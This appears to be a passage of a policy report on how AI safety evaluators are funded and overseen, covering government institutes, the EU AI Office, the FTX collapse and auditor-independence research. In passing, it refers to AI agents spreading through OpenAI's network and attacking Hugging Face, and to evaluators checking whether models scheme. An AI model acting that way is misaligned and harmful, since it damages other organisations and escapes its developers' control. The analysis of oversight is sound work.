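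Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, require access to a model through an API or to its source code, and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also make a company reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

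The EU AI Act does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. It covers models that companies put on the European market, so a company might argue that it does not apply to a model used only by its own staff. METR and four companies jointly studied such internal models in early 2026. The AI Office's enforcement powers are only four months old, so there is little record of how it has used them.

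A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Signatories are exempt from this testing if they search properly but cannot find a qualified evaluator. Companies could therefore skip outside testing when evaluators are scarce and overworked.

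The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but their work also included funding research and promoting the use of AI. That year the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety.

| | UK AISI | US CAISSI | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $80M a year, before the new £120M | $10M a year | About €9M in contracts for outside help, besides its own staff |
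| Power to demand a model | None | None | Yes, for models on the European market |
| Access before release | By agreement | By agreement | No general right to approve models |
| Public assessments | Continuing | Mostly stopped by June 2026 | Enforcement began in August 2026 |

### Illinois and the White House accord

Review is voluntary in the United States except in Illinois, which requires an annual audit. Outside auditors do this work, and the requirement doesn't create a state testing body.

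At the federal level, companies have instead signed a voluntary accord. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed it at the White House on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" to check them, and have a board committee review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026: *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

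The original accord had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors, form internal monitoring teams, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of the month. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

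The accord could greatly increase demand for outside reviewers without creating any new ones. Six companies now have less than a month to find auditors, and METR will not accept payment from them. Large consulting firms have the staff to take on the work quickly, though they may have few people who understand frontier models. Anthropic may count Accenture, which it already pays, as its auditor. If so, the accord would add less scrutiny of Anthropic than of a company that previously had no outside evaluator.

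### Shared contracts and staff

Public bodies also buy help from the nonprofits they might have to replace. AISI funds and partners with METR. The European AI Office pays METR to advise it on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. If METR's methods missed a kind of danger, the AI Office could miss it too, and their matching conclusions would look like independent confirmation. METR also belongs to an AI safety consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency.

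Epoch AI gave technical advice to the European AI Office in 2026 and advised the UK's science department in 2024 and 2025. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants and to keep full editorial control over work it can publish, though some government advice has to stay private. These contracts make Epoch slightly less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but governments and the public may be relying on the same estimates as a result.

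Private donors also sometimes help pay for public programs. The National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy jointly funded an AI safety program worth slightly more than CAISSI receives in a year.

These organizations also draw on the same people. Jade Leung helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI and worked at OpenAI before she became AISI's chief technology officer. She was also the prime minister's AI adviser. When she stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026, AISI and the prime minister's office lost the same full-time expert. She is still involved as AISI's vice-chair and as an adviser to a government AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

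Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, now leads the new alignment organization Resolution. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is about twice AISI's implied annual budget, so philanthropic funders can compete for staff with even the best-funded government evaluator. In the United States, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISSI's predecessor, later joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano is not taking part in CAISSI's model evaluations because of his move to the OpenAI Foundation's board.

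### Political risk

AISI has survived a change of governing party. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and Labour kept it. In 2025, Labour changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and narrowed its focus to serious risks such as cyberattacks. Burnham, also from Labour, has credited Sunak with creating a "global asset" and is increasing AISI's budget.

The American center began under President Biden and has been much less stable. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been filling in. In October a White House official said three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. The official blamed poor coordination with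 the Commerce Department.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because an agency can gain influence over policy while telling the public less. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company might benefit from a tester that governments trust, but its request also shows that a public body can need political help from a company it tests.

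A government may also be in conflict with a company whose models it evaluates. In early 2026 Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, though a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

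There is no public sign that this dispute stopped government testing. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards months after the dispute began. American officials still wanted to review Anthropic's new models in September, and Anthropic's chief executive signed the accord four days after the appeals ruling. But CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders would have struggled to tell if it had skipped a test. The dispute could also make an honest result less convincing. If CAISI reported that Claude was dangerous, Anthropic could point out that the administration was fighting it in court.

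British testers are exposed to American politics too, because nearly all the models they most need to test come from American companies. The White House's September request to review new models first could reduce AISI's access without any decision by the British government.

### How much backup governments provide

Government money is a limited backup. AISI and CAISSI together have about $90 million a year, about 5 percent of what eleven private grantmakers expect to give to AI safety in 2026. This money does not depend on Dustin Moskovitz, and a fall in AI share prices would not automatically reduce it. If Coefficient stopped giving, AISI could keep testing models. But neither body could replace the hundreds of millions of dollars in nonprofit research funding, and most of their spending goes to their own work.

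Government bodies add much less backup for access to models. AISI, CAISI and METR all rely on companies' consent, so a company that turned against outside testing could refuse all three. Refusing a government would probably be riskier politically, but less so if that government dislikes regulation. The European AI Office can require access, at least to models on the European market. If it appointed METR's staff as independent experts, they could examine a model that its developer had refused to show them.

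Specialists are the hardest resource to replace, since public bodies hire mostly from the same small group as nonprofits and AI companies. They can also draw on a few people outside that group, including staff at federally funded research centers. The Federation of American Scientists names four such centers, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. The centers' agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI companies for money. Their staff could probably take over some tests of hacking ability fairly quickly. They would take longer to learn how to judge whether a model is scheming, because most people with that experience work at AI companies, AISI or nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

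## What happens when a shared dependency fails

AI safety has had one large failure of a shared dependency, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Over the previous nine months, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the field's biggest donors. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Organizations that had little to do with one another lost income they were counting on, and some had to find lawyers and work out whether they would have to return grants they had already spent.

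### The FTX Future Fund

Most of this money came through the FTX Future Fund, which launched in February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by September 1, according to Fortune (2022). Most of that went to other causes, such as preventing pandemics, but about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August. Because the $32 million covers only about six months, the fund was giving to AI safety at a rate of roughly $60 million a year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* treats the $32 million as a full year's giving. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave the field about $46 million in 2023, so the FTX Future Fund may well have been the larger donor for a few months.

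By the middle of 2022 the fund had made 76 grants and investments in AI. Sixty of them, averaging less than $200,000 each, came through "regrantors," outsiders to whom the fund gave budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. With more than 100 regrantors, the fund drew on an unusually wide range of opinion about what to support. But all the money came from one company, so the regrantors all lost their budgets at the same time.

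The fund's staff resigned the week FTX collapsed and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its promised grants. Multi-year grants, which usually protect a nonprofit from sudden changes, gave little protection. The news organization ProPublica learned that the payments another Bankman-Fried charity had promised for April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold.

### Returning money already received

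FTX's grantees also risked having to return money they had already received. Under American bankruptcy law, the people winding up a failed company can often recover gifts it made in the previous two years if it was insolvent at the time, because it got nothing of equal value in return. A nonprofit may therefore have to repay a grant it has spent in good faith. Investments are safer for the recipient. Anthropic kept the $500 million that FTX had invested because FTX had received shares in exchange, which the bankruptcy estate later sold to help repay FTX's customers.

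The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. They pursued the largest first and decided that the smallest weren't worth the legal costs. By spring 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them.

| Organization | Money from FTX | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25M | Returned by 2024, minus legal and administrative costs |
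| Center for AI Safety | $6.5M | FTX's new managers sought information in October 2023 |
| Lightcone | About $4M | Returned about half after a lawsuit |
| Effective Ventures UK | $4.2M | Returned in full |
| Effective Ventures US | $22.5M | Returned in full |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then included the team that became METR, had the easiest decision. It had spent little of its FTX grant and had other supporters ready to fill the gap, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022). It concluded that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In the month FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant to ARC of $1.25 million, the same amount as the FTX grant. This suggests the new grant was a replacement, though Open Philanthropy described it only as general support.

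ARC thought the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. Lightcone was in roughly that position, since it had spent or committed almost all of its FTX grants by the time the exchange failed. It offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate refused and sued.

Lightcone eventually returned about half of what it had received and spent another 15 percent on legal fees, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Jaan Tallinn and a company linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) provided $1.7 million toward the settlement, partly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn expected to withhold half of what SFF's recommenders later allocated to Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million.

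FTX had also encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Lightcone bought a Berkeley hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into a conference campus. FTX never paid for the campus directly, but Lightcone still owed $1 million a year in interest after FTX collapsed. Lightcone's annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million. When Good Ventures also withdrew in 2024, Lightcone had lost two of its three largest funders.

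The third, SFF, could not easily make up the difference. About half of its recommenders usually have to stay out of decisions about Lightcone because they are friends with its staff. This is a sensible rule against conflicts of interest, but it costs a well-connected organization money when few other donors remain.

PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that FTX's new managers asked for information about the $6.5 million payment to the Center for AI Safety, but their request doesn't establish that the center owed or repaid anything. BERI, the fiscal sponsor that hosted MATS until 2024, returned all its FTX funds.

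### The break-up of Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures was the legal host of about a dozen projects and had received money from FTX. On November 19, 2022, its British charity told the regulator, the Charity Commission, that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies. One of the charity's trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund. The regulator opened a statutory inquiry a month after the charity's disclosure.

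The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) was fairly favorable to Effective Ventures. It found that the trustees had acted quickly, set the FTX money aside and sought legal advice, and it found no evidence that they had mishandled conflicts of interest over that money. But the charity's administration had not kept up with its growth. It did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. It had no dedicated finance team until that year, and in mid-2022 its only in-house lawyer had just started.

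On December 13, 2023, Effective Ventures announced that its British and American charities had together paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The regulator's figure of $4,246,503 covers only the British charity, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one. Effective Ventures said new donations to its projects would not pay for the settlement, because the money had come either from FTX or from donors who supported this use of it. A law firm's investigation found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud.

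In the same announcement, Effective Ventures said it would spin off all its projects over the next one to two years. At the time of the announcement, the projects had shared its legal uncertainty for 13 months. Each project now needed its own board, administrative staff and legal entity, including those that had been happy with the old arrangement.

### Why the losses came together

FTX's collapse threatened nonprofits' past grants, hosts and trustees as well as their income, whereas the loss of an ordinary donor affects only income. It also threatened the field's reputation. At Effective Ventures, the two trustees who knew FTX best had to stay out of decisions about it, and both later resigned. On legal advice, the organization also restricted what staff and trustees could say in public, which limited its leaders' ability to explain themselves when people most wanted to hear from them. Lightcone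 Infrastructure reports that activity fell across practically everything associated with effective altruism.

Some backup funders were also connected to the failure. The Future Fund had given Longview Philanthropy money to pass on to other groups, and Longview was legally part of Effective Ventures. A researcher who lost an FTX grant and turned to Longview would have been applying to an organization that had lost the same donor and whose legal host was facing an inquiry.

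The field suddenly had less money and more applicants. Open Philanthropy was the obvious source of replacement funding, but it first paused most new commitments in its AI and related programs while it reconsidered its standard for grants. It then invited applications from grantees whom the Future Fund had left without support. Some organizations had reserves that let them wait. Individual donors also helped. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023. Both had made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, so Lightcone might have lost these donations too if the whole industry had collapsed rather than one exchange.

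ARC, the Center for AI Safety and Lightcone all survived. But looking only at organizations probably understates the damage, because it misses a researcher who lost a $100,000 grant and took another job.

The collapse also left funding more concentrated, as *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues. In 2023 SFF gave AI safety about $30 million and Open Philanthropy gave $46 million, about 60 percent of the two funders' total. Had FTX still been giving $60 million a year, Open Philanthropy's share of the three funders' total would have been about a third. But FTX could never have kept up that pace honestly, so some of the earlier diversity was only apparent. Legal hosting became less concentrated, because the projects that left Effective Ventures no longer shared one legal body.

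### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how much a shared cause matters. Let *p* be the probability that any one organization fails in a given period, and let *b* be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause shared by all. For three organizations,

P(all three fail) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)³

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, which takes down all three. The second is the chance that each fails for its own reasons.

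If three organizations each have a 0.1 probability of failing (*p*) and share nothing (*b* = 0), the probability that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.001. If 30 percent of failures are shared (*b* = 0.3), that probability is 0.03 + 0.07³, or about 0.030. Each organization is as likely to fail as before, but losing all three is about 30 times as likely.

Adding a fourth organization would reduce the probability of total failure from 0.001 to 0.0001 if all four were independent. If 30 percent of failures were shared, the probability would barely change, because the fourth would fail from the same cause as the others.

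These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *b* for AI safety organizations. The model also assumes that a shared failure destroys every organization, whereas the FTX collapse cost Lightcone most of its budget and ARC very little. It ignores later effects on the survivors, which may grow stronger by hiring a failed organization's staff or be drawn into its legal troubles.

### Whether varied income helps nonprofits survive

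Having several kinds of income seems to help nonprofits a little. Hung and Hager's 2019 meta-analysis of 40 studies found a small positive association between varied income and financial health. Individual studies disagree. Carroll and Stater found in 2009 that American nonprofits with more varied income had steadier revenue, but Chikoto and Neely found in 2014 that nonprofits with concentrated income built up their financial capacity faster.

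Both results could be right, because steadiness and growth are different. Every new source of money brings its own applications, reports and conditions, and a small staff may do better by learning to satisfy one funder. In 2007, Foster and Fine studied American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had grown past $50 million in annual revenue. Most had grown by raising the bulk of their money from one type of source. The study included only successes, so it can't show how many nonprofits took the same approach and closed.

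This research is also an imperfect guide to AI safety because it usually measures variety by type of income, such as donations, government grants and fees, and not by whether the sources could fail together. METR's funding would look concentrated by this measure because it comes mainly from donations, even though its donors made their money in many different ways. A group that combined gifts from Anthropic employees with consulting fees from Anthropic would look more varied, but one bad year at Anthropic could cut both.

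### Subpoenas and political attacks

Many organizations can face legal and political pressure at once, even if their funding is unaffected. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to restructure, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. They included Encode, which campaigns for AI laws; the Midas Project, a very small watchdog; and the Future of Life Institute, a larger group that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics.

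OpenAI had some grounds for subpoenaing Encode, which had filed a brief opposing the restructuring in Musk's lawsuit. But Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI also demanded his private communications about SB 53, California's AI transparency bill, which had no obvious connection to Musk. Subpoenas to groups that had taken no part in the lawsuit were also hard to justify. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said insurers then refused to cover his organization. A large foundation can hand a subpoena to its lawyers, but a group of two or three people may have to stop its other work to answer one.

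The subpoenas did not silence these groups. Calvin and Johnston described the subpoenas publicly, an OpenAI employee criticized the company over them, and SB 53 became law.

In Washington, opponents of AI regulation often treat the field's funders and grantees as a single network. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies through another nonprofit. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favor. Kevin Bass similarly treated a chain of donors as one organization in his claim about METR and Anthropic.

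These critics are right that much of the money comes from the same source, but that doesn't show that the recipients take orders from it. Some want to help AI companies build safer models, while others want to stop the companies altogether. The accusation can do damage even if it is wrong. If Congress investigated Coefficient Giving, dozens of grantees might have to produce records in the same month, and officials might avoid all of them, including those that disagreed with Coefficient. An organization can't easily protect itself by finding another donor, because critics can say that the new donor belongs to the same network.

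### Four failures that could happen now

If Coefficient Giving stopped making grants, MATS and Epoch AI would be most obviously at risk, because they depend on it for nearly all their donations. They would probably have more warning than FTX's grantees did. Epoch's October 2026 grant, for example, should last until late 2027 if it spends the money evenly. Unlike a bankruptcy estate, a donor that changes its mind can't demand past grants back. Redwood Research might have much less time, because its reserves were small compared with its new grant.

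To replace Coefficient, the other ten grantmakers in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* would have to more than double what they expect to give in 2026 and would need people to investigate its grantees. The effects would depend heavily on why Coefficient left. If only Good Ventures stopped paying, Coefficient's staff could take their knowledge of the field to other donors. If a scandal destroyed trust in Coefficient, the donors it advises might leave as well.

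A fall in AI share prices would do damage more slowly and affect more organizations. It would hurt those that rely on money from AI company employees, Tallinn or the OpenAI Foundation. Money that a donor-advised fund has already raised by selling shares would be safe. The risk may be greatest before Anthropic's lock-up ends, when a crash could wipe out gifts that organizations were counting on to pay staff they had already hired.

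Governments and older foundations could replace some of the lost money, since their budgets depend much less on AI. Coefficient would be a less reliable backup because part of its main donors' charitable money is also in Anthropic shares.

If one company ended outside access, evaluators could lose the ability to examine its unreleased models within a day. The METR team inside Anthropic, for example, would have to stop work immediately. General research could move to a competitor's model or an open-weight one, probably within weeks, but evaluations of the company's own models could not.

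Who could step in would depend on whom the company had excluded. SecureBio, Accenture or the UK's AI Security Institute might continue if the company dropped only METR. If it dropped everyone, only the European AI Office could still demand access, and probably not to models that the company used only internally. The public might not find out for months if the agreement let the company withdraw without announcing it, as METR's did for the Frontier Risk Report.

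METR could stop operating because of events such as a lawsuit, a serious leak of company secrets, or the departure of a few senior researchers. Its current reviews would stop immediately. The AI Security Institute would lose a partner, the European AI Office would lose an adviser, and five AI companies would lose an evaluator that knows how the others work. METR's published methods would remain available, and Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute could take over parts of its work.

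A new organization could probably hire METR's staff within a few months, and donors might give it the money they had not yet paid METR. It would then need each company to sign a new access agreement, and the companies might refuse after a leak.

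## Whether dependence changes what evaluators report

Donors and AI companies may influence an evaluator without threatening to withdraw support, because the evaluator already knows that they could. In a few other fields, researchers have compared auditors' reports with the truth, or with reports by people who had less to lose, and found that who chooses and pays the auditor strongly affects what the auditor reports. Nobody has yet run a similar comparison for AI, where the evidence consists mainly of what evaluators have admitted and what they have published.

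### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they choose and pay. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test what would happen if factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

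Their two-year experiment put about half of 473 plants under a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fixed fee of 45,000 rupees covered the work and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

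Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

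Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came more from the arrangement than from the honesty of particular auditors. Gujarat already had rules to protect auditors' independence. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. These rules achieved little while the factories chose and paid their auditors.

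The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, fixed fees and repeat measurements together. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

Among AI evaluators, Accenture most resembles the old Gujarat auditors, since Anthropic both chose it and pays it. Apollo Research's commercial testing is similar. METR takes no payment, but it can work only where a company lets it in, so it has some of the same reason to be agreeable. AI evaluation has no equivalent of the engineering colleges, which could enter a factory and measure the same chimney again.

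Pollution is also easier to measure than AI risk. A Gujarat auditor who wanted to please a factory had to report a false number, which someone else could catch. An AI evaluator could please a company by choosing a less revealing test or describing the results in milder terms.

Many of the false readings in Gujarat fell just below the legal limit. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, when its private central estimate was just under double. That single estimate can't show a similar pattern, and Anthropic was describing itself. METR, the outside reviewer, questioned the wording.

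### Drug trials and credit ratings

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely to find that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. The usual measures of study quality did not explain these differences.

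Heres and colleagues (2006) examined head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that about 90 percent of the sponsored ones favored the sponsor's own drug. Manufacturers may choose to pay for trials of drugs that are more likely to work, but that can't explain this result, because rival companies tested the same drugs against each other and the drugs could not all be better than one another. A sponsor can produce this result without falsifying anything, for example by giving patients a poorly chosen dose of the rival drug or by measuring the side effect that its own drug avoids.

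These trials are more like AI companies' tests of their own models, or benchmarks that a company commissions, than like the work of METR, which designs its own tests and takes no fee. But a sponsor can also shape an outside investigation by choosing what it covers, as when OpenAI did not let METR and Redwood Research examine part of its agents' behavior before the attack on Hugging Face.

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, offer a natural experiment. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied 797 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before 1974, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers that year, its ratings rose to match, mainly for bonds with larger expected fees or lower quality,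 where an agency had the most to gain from being generous.

Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied how one agency rated collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The staff who monitored existing ratings judged these products more accurately than the more business-oriented staff who issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

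Like AI evaluators, credit rating agencies are few in number, see confidential information, and give judgments that outsiders can't easily repeat. But some bonds default, so after several years and thousands of ratings, researchers can tell which agencies were too generous. Catastrophes caused by AI are much too rare to show whether an evaluator was right to call a risk low.

Issuers can also shop around for the best rating. AI companies have had less opportunity to do this because there are few evaluators. The White House accord may change that by bringing in large firms that compete for the work.

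The client pays in all three fields, so this evidence is a stronger reason to worry about Accenture than about METR. The evidence doesn't show whether free access, friendships or a donor's shares have similar effects.

### What METR has left out

The clearest evidence of influence on an AI evaluator comes from METR, which admits that it sometimes left claims unflattering to AI companies out of the Frontier Risk Report when those claims were neither solid nor central. This would matter most if METR kept equally weak claims that flattered the companies.

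If an evaluator cuts weak claims from a draft only when they are unflattering, the report can be too favorable even if every remaining sentence is true. METR doesn't say whether it also cut weak flattering claims.

METR's staff also had to decide which claims were solid while knowing which ones a company would dislike. An evaluator may ask for more proof of a claim that will cause an argument, and sincerely believe they are being careful.

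METR disclosed this voluntarily, which is also evidence of its honesty. Trusting METR less than an evaluator that has disclosed nothing would be unfair, and probably mistaken, because other evaluators may make the same compromises without mentioning them.

Readers have even less evidence when a company can edit the text. METR (2026) wrote a summary of its Claude Mythos 5.2 evaluation for Anthropic's safety document. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final version. METR called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. Anthropic may have changed nothing important, but readers can't compare the final text with METR's draft. METR disclosed the arrangement and directed readers to the longer assessment it had published under its own name four days earlier.

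### Critics with ties to Anthropic

Several organizations with ties to Anthropic have criticized it publicly. In May, METR found Anthropic's evidence about automated research inadequate, partly because a survey was badly designed. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. This was a serious gap, and in November METR concluded that such a speedup was probably under way. It also disputed Anthropic's public description of the speedup as less than twofold.

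But in both cases METR still agreed that the models it was considering posed a low risk of catastrophe. It would be much harder to tell Anthropic that a finished model was too dangerous to release. The November finding was also less awkward for Anthropic than it may seem. People worried about AI were alarmed that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but an investor deciding two weeks later whether to buy its shares might have been pleased.

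The ratings group SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times while receiving money from an investor in Anthropic and advice from an Anthropic researcher. In October 2024, for example, it cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because it thought a new version of the company's safety policy was less specific. These ties did not prevent the downgrades, but they could have made them smaller or later.

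The Center for AI Safety went much further on November 18, 2026, the day Anthropic priced its shares, when it published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The center accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also criticized Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. The signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and the center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

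The center has received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, but it still criticized Anthropic. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, also became an adviser to Anthropic's competitor xAI when it launched in 2023. There is no evidence that this affected the statement. Still, readers who discount praise from people with ties to Anthropic have reason to be a little careful with criticism from people connected to its rivals.

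SaferAI and the Center for AI Safety can do this work without Anthropic's help, because SaferAI grades published policies and anyone can organize a statement. Their criticism is therefore evidence that donors with Anthropic shares don't always silence the organizations they support, but we can infer very little from it about evaluators that need unreleased models. METR needs such models, and its criticism has been more limited and much milder. This may be because METR depends on access, or because evaluators generally try to sound neutral. It is hard to tell which from outside.

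### Findings that nobody sees

Published criticism can't show how much influence companies have over evaluators, because nobody knows how much criticism went unpublished. Suppose one evaluator publishes six of its ten unflattering findings about a company, and another publishes all three of its unflattering findings about a different company. The first would look twice as tough, even though it withheld four findings.

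Antidepressant trials show how much published results can leave out. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives trial results whether or not a journal publishes them. The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that made the results look positive, and 3 were presented as not positive. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive in the journals, while the FDA considered only 51 percent of all the trials positive.

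Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials because the FDA had a complete list, but there is no equivalent list of AI evaluations. A company could have left the Frontier Risk Report without METR announcing it, and evaluators don't publish every request that a company refuses. Even a complete list of evaluations would omit any idea that a researcher dropped for fear of upsetting a company, and there may be no draft or email recording it.

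For the same reason, a friendly report isn't evidence of influence. The company may have done well.

Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can evaluate them. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they could check its scientific judgment. Companies would then find it harder to get away with choosing an overly friendly evaluator. She offers METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face as a good but imperfect example, since it described its methods but didn't include METR's code or the instructions METR gave its AI tools.

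This would help most with biased interpretation. It would help less with a subject the company had excluded from the start, such as the agents' earlier spread through OpenAI's network, because there would be no evidence to publish.

### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give employee-like access to outside evaluators such as METR. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges answered that METR was too small, too close to Anthropic and financially entangled with it, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

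Gyges considers the personal ties the most serious. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit, and the whole firm might have to withdraw if its managers had that kind of history with the client's managers. METR discloses its social ties in general terms, but it isn't bound by rules as strict as those for accountants.

Gyges is mostly right on this point. METR would probably struggle to qualify as an auditor of Anthropic under those rules. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would give readers more than METR's own word that its policy works. But Gyges also concludes that METR was "never meaningfully independent," which is harder to accept after METR's criticism in May.

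Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to record what Anthropic does, let alone check it. METR has told journalists that it employs about 35 people, while Anthropic employs more than 5,000. METR could use its $71 million in recent commitments to grow. At $500,000 per person per year, that would pay for 47 more people for three years. But METR has long found it harder to recruit good researchers than to pay them.

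Inspectors can be effective by checking only a sample. In Gujarat, a system that included repeating a fifth of the readings greatly reduced false reports. Spot checks work when the people being inspected don't know what will be examined and can't refuse. Anthropic could turn down individual requests during the November assessment, so METR was probably limited less by its small staff than by its inability to make Anthropic comply.

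Gyges's financial argument has two parts, the first about free tokens. Tokens are the main product AI companies sell, and the free ones would be worth millions of dollars to METR. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used most of its free tokens in the November assessment for data analysis, so Anthropic was supplying a research tool rather than a model to test. METR could have paid for this use, and perhaps should have, since the amount was probably small compared with its donations.

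The second part traces funding through several organizations. Gyges writes that METR's latest funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main donors invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone quietly understood the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

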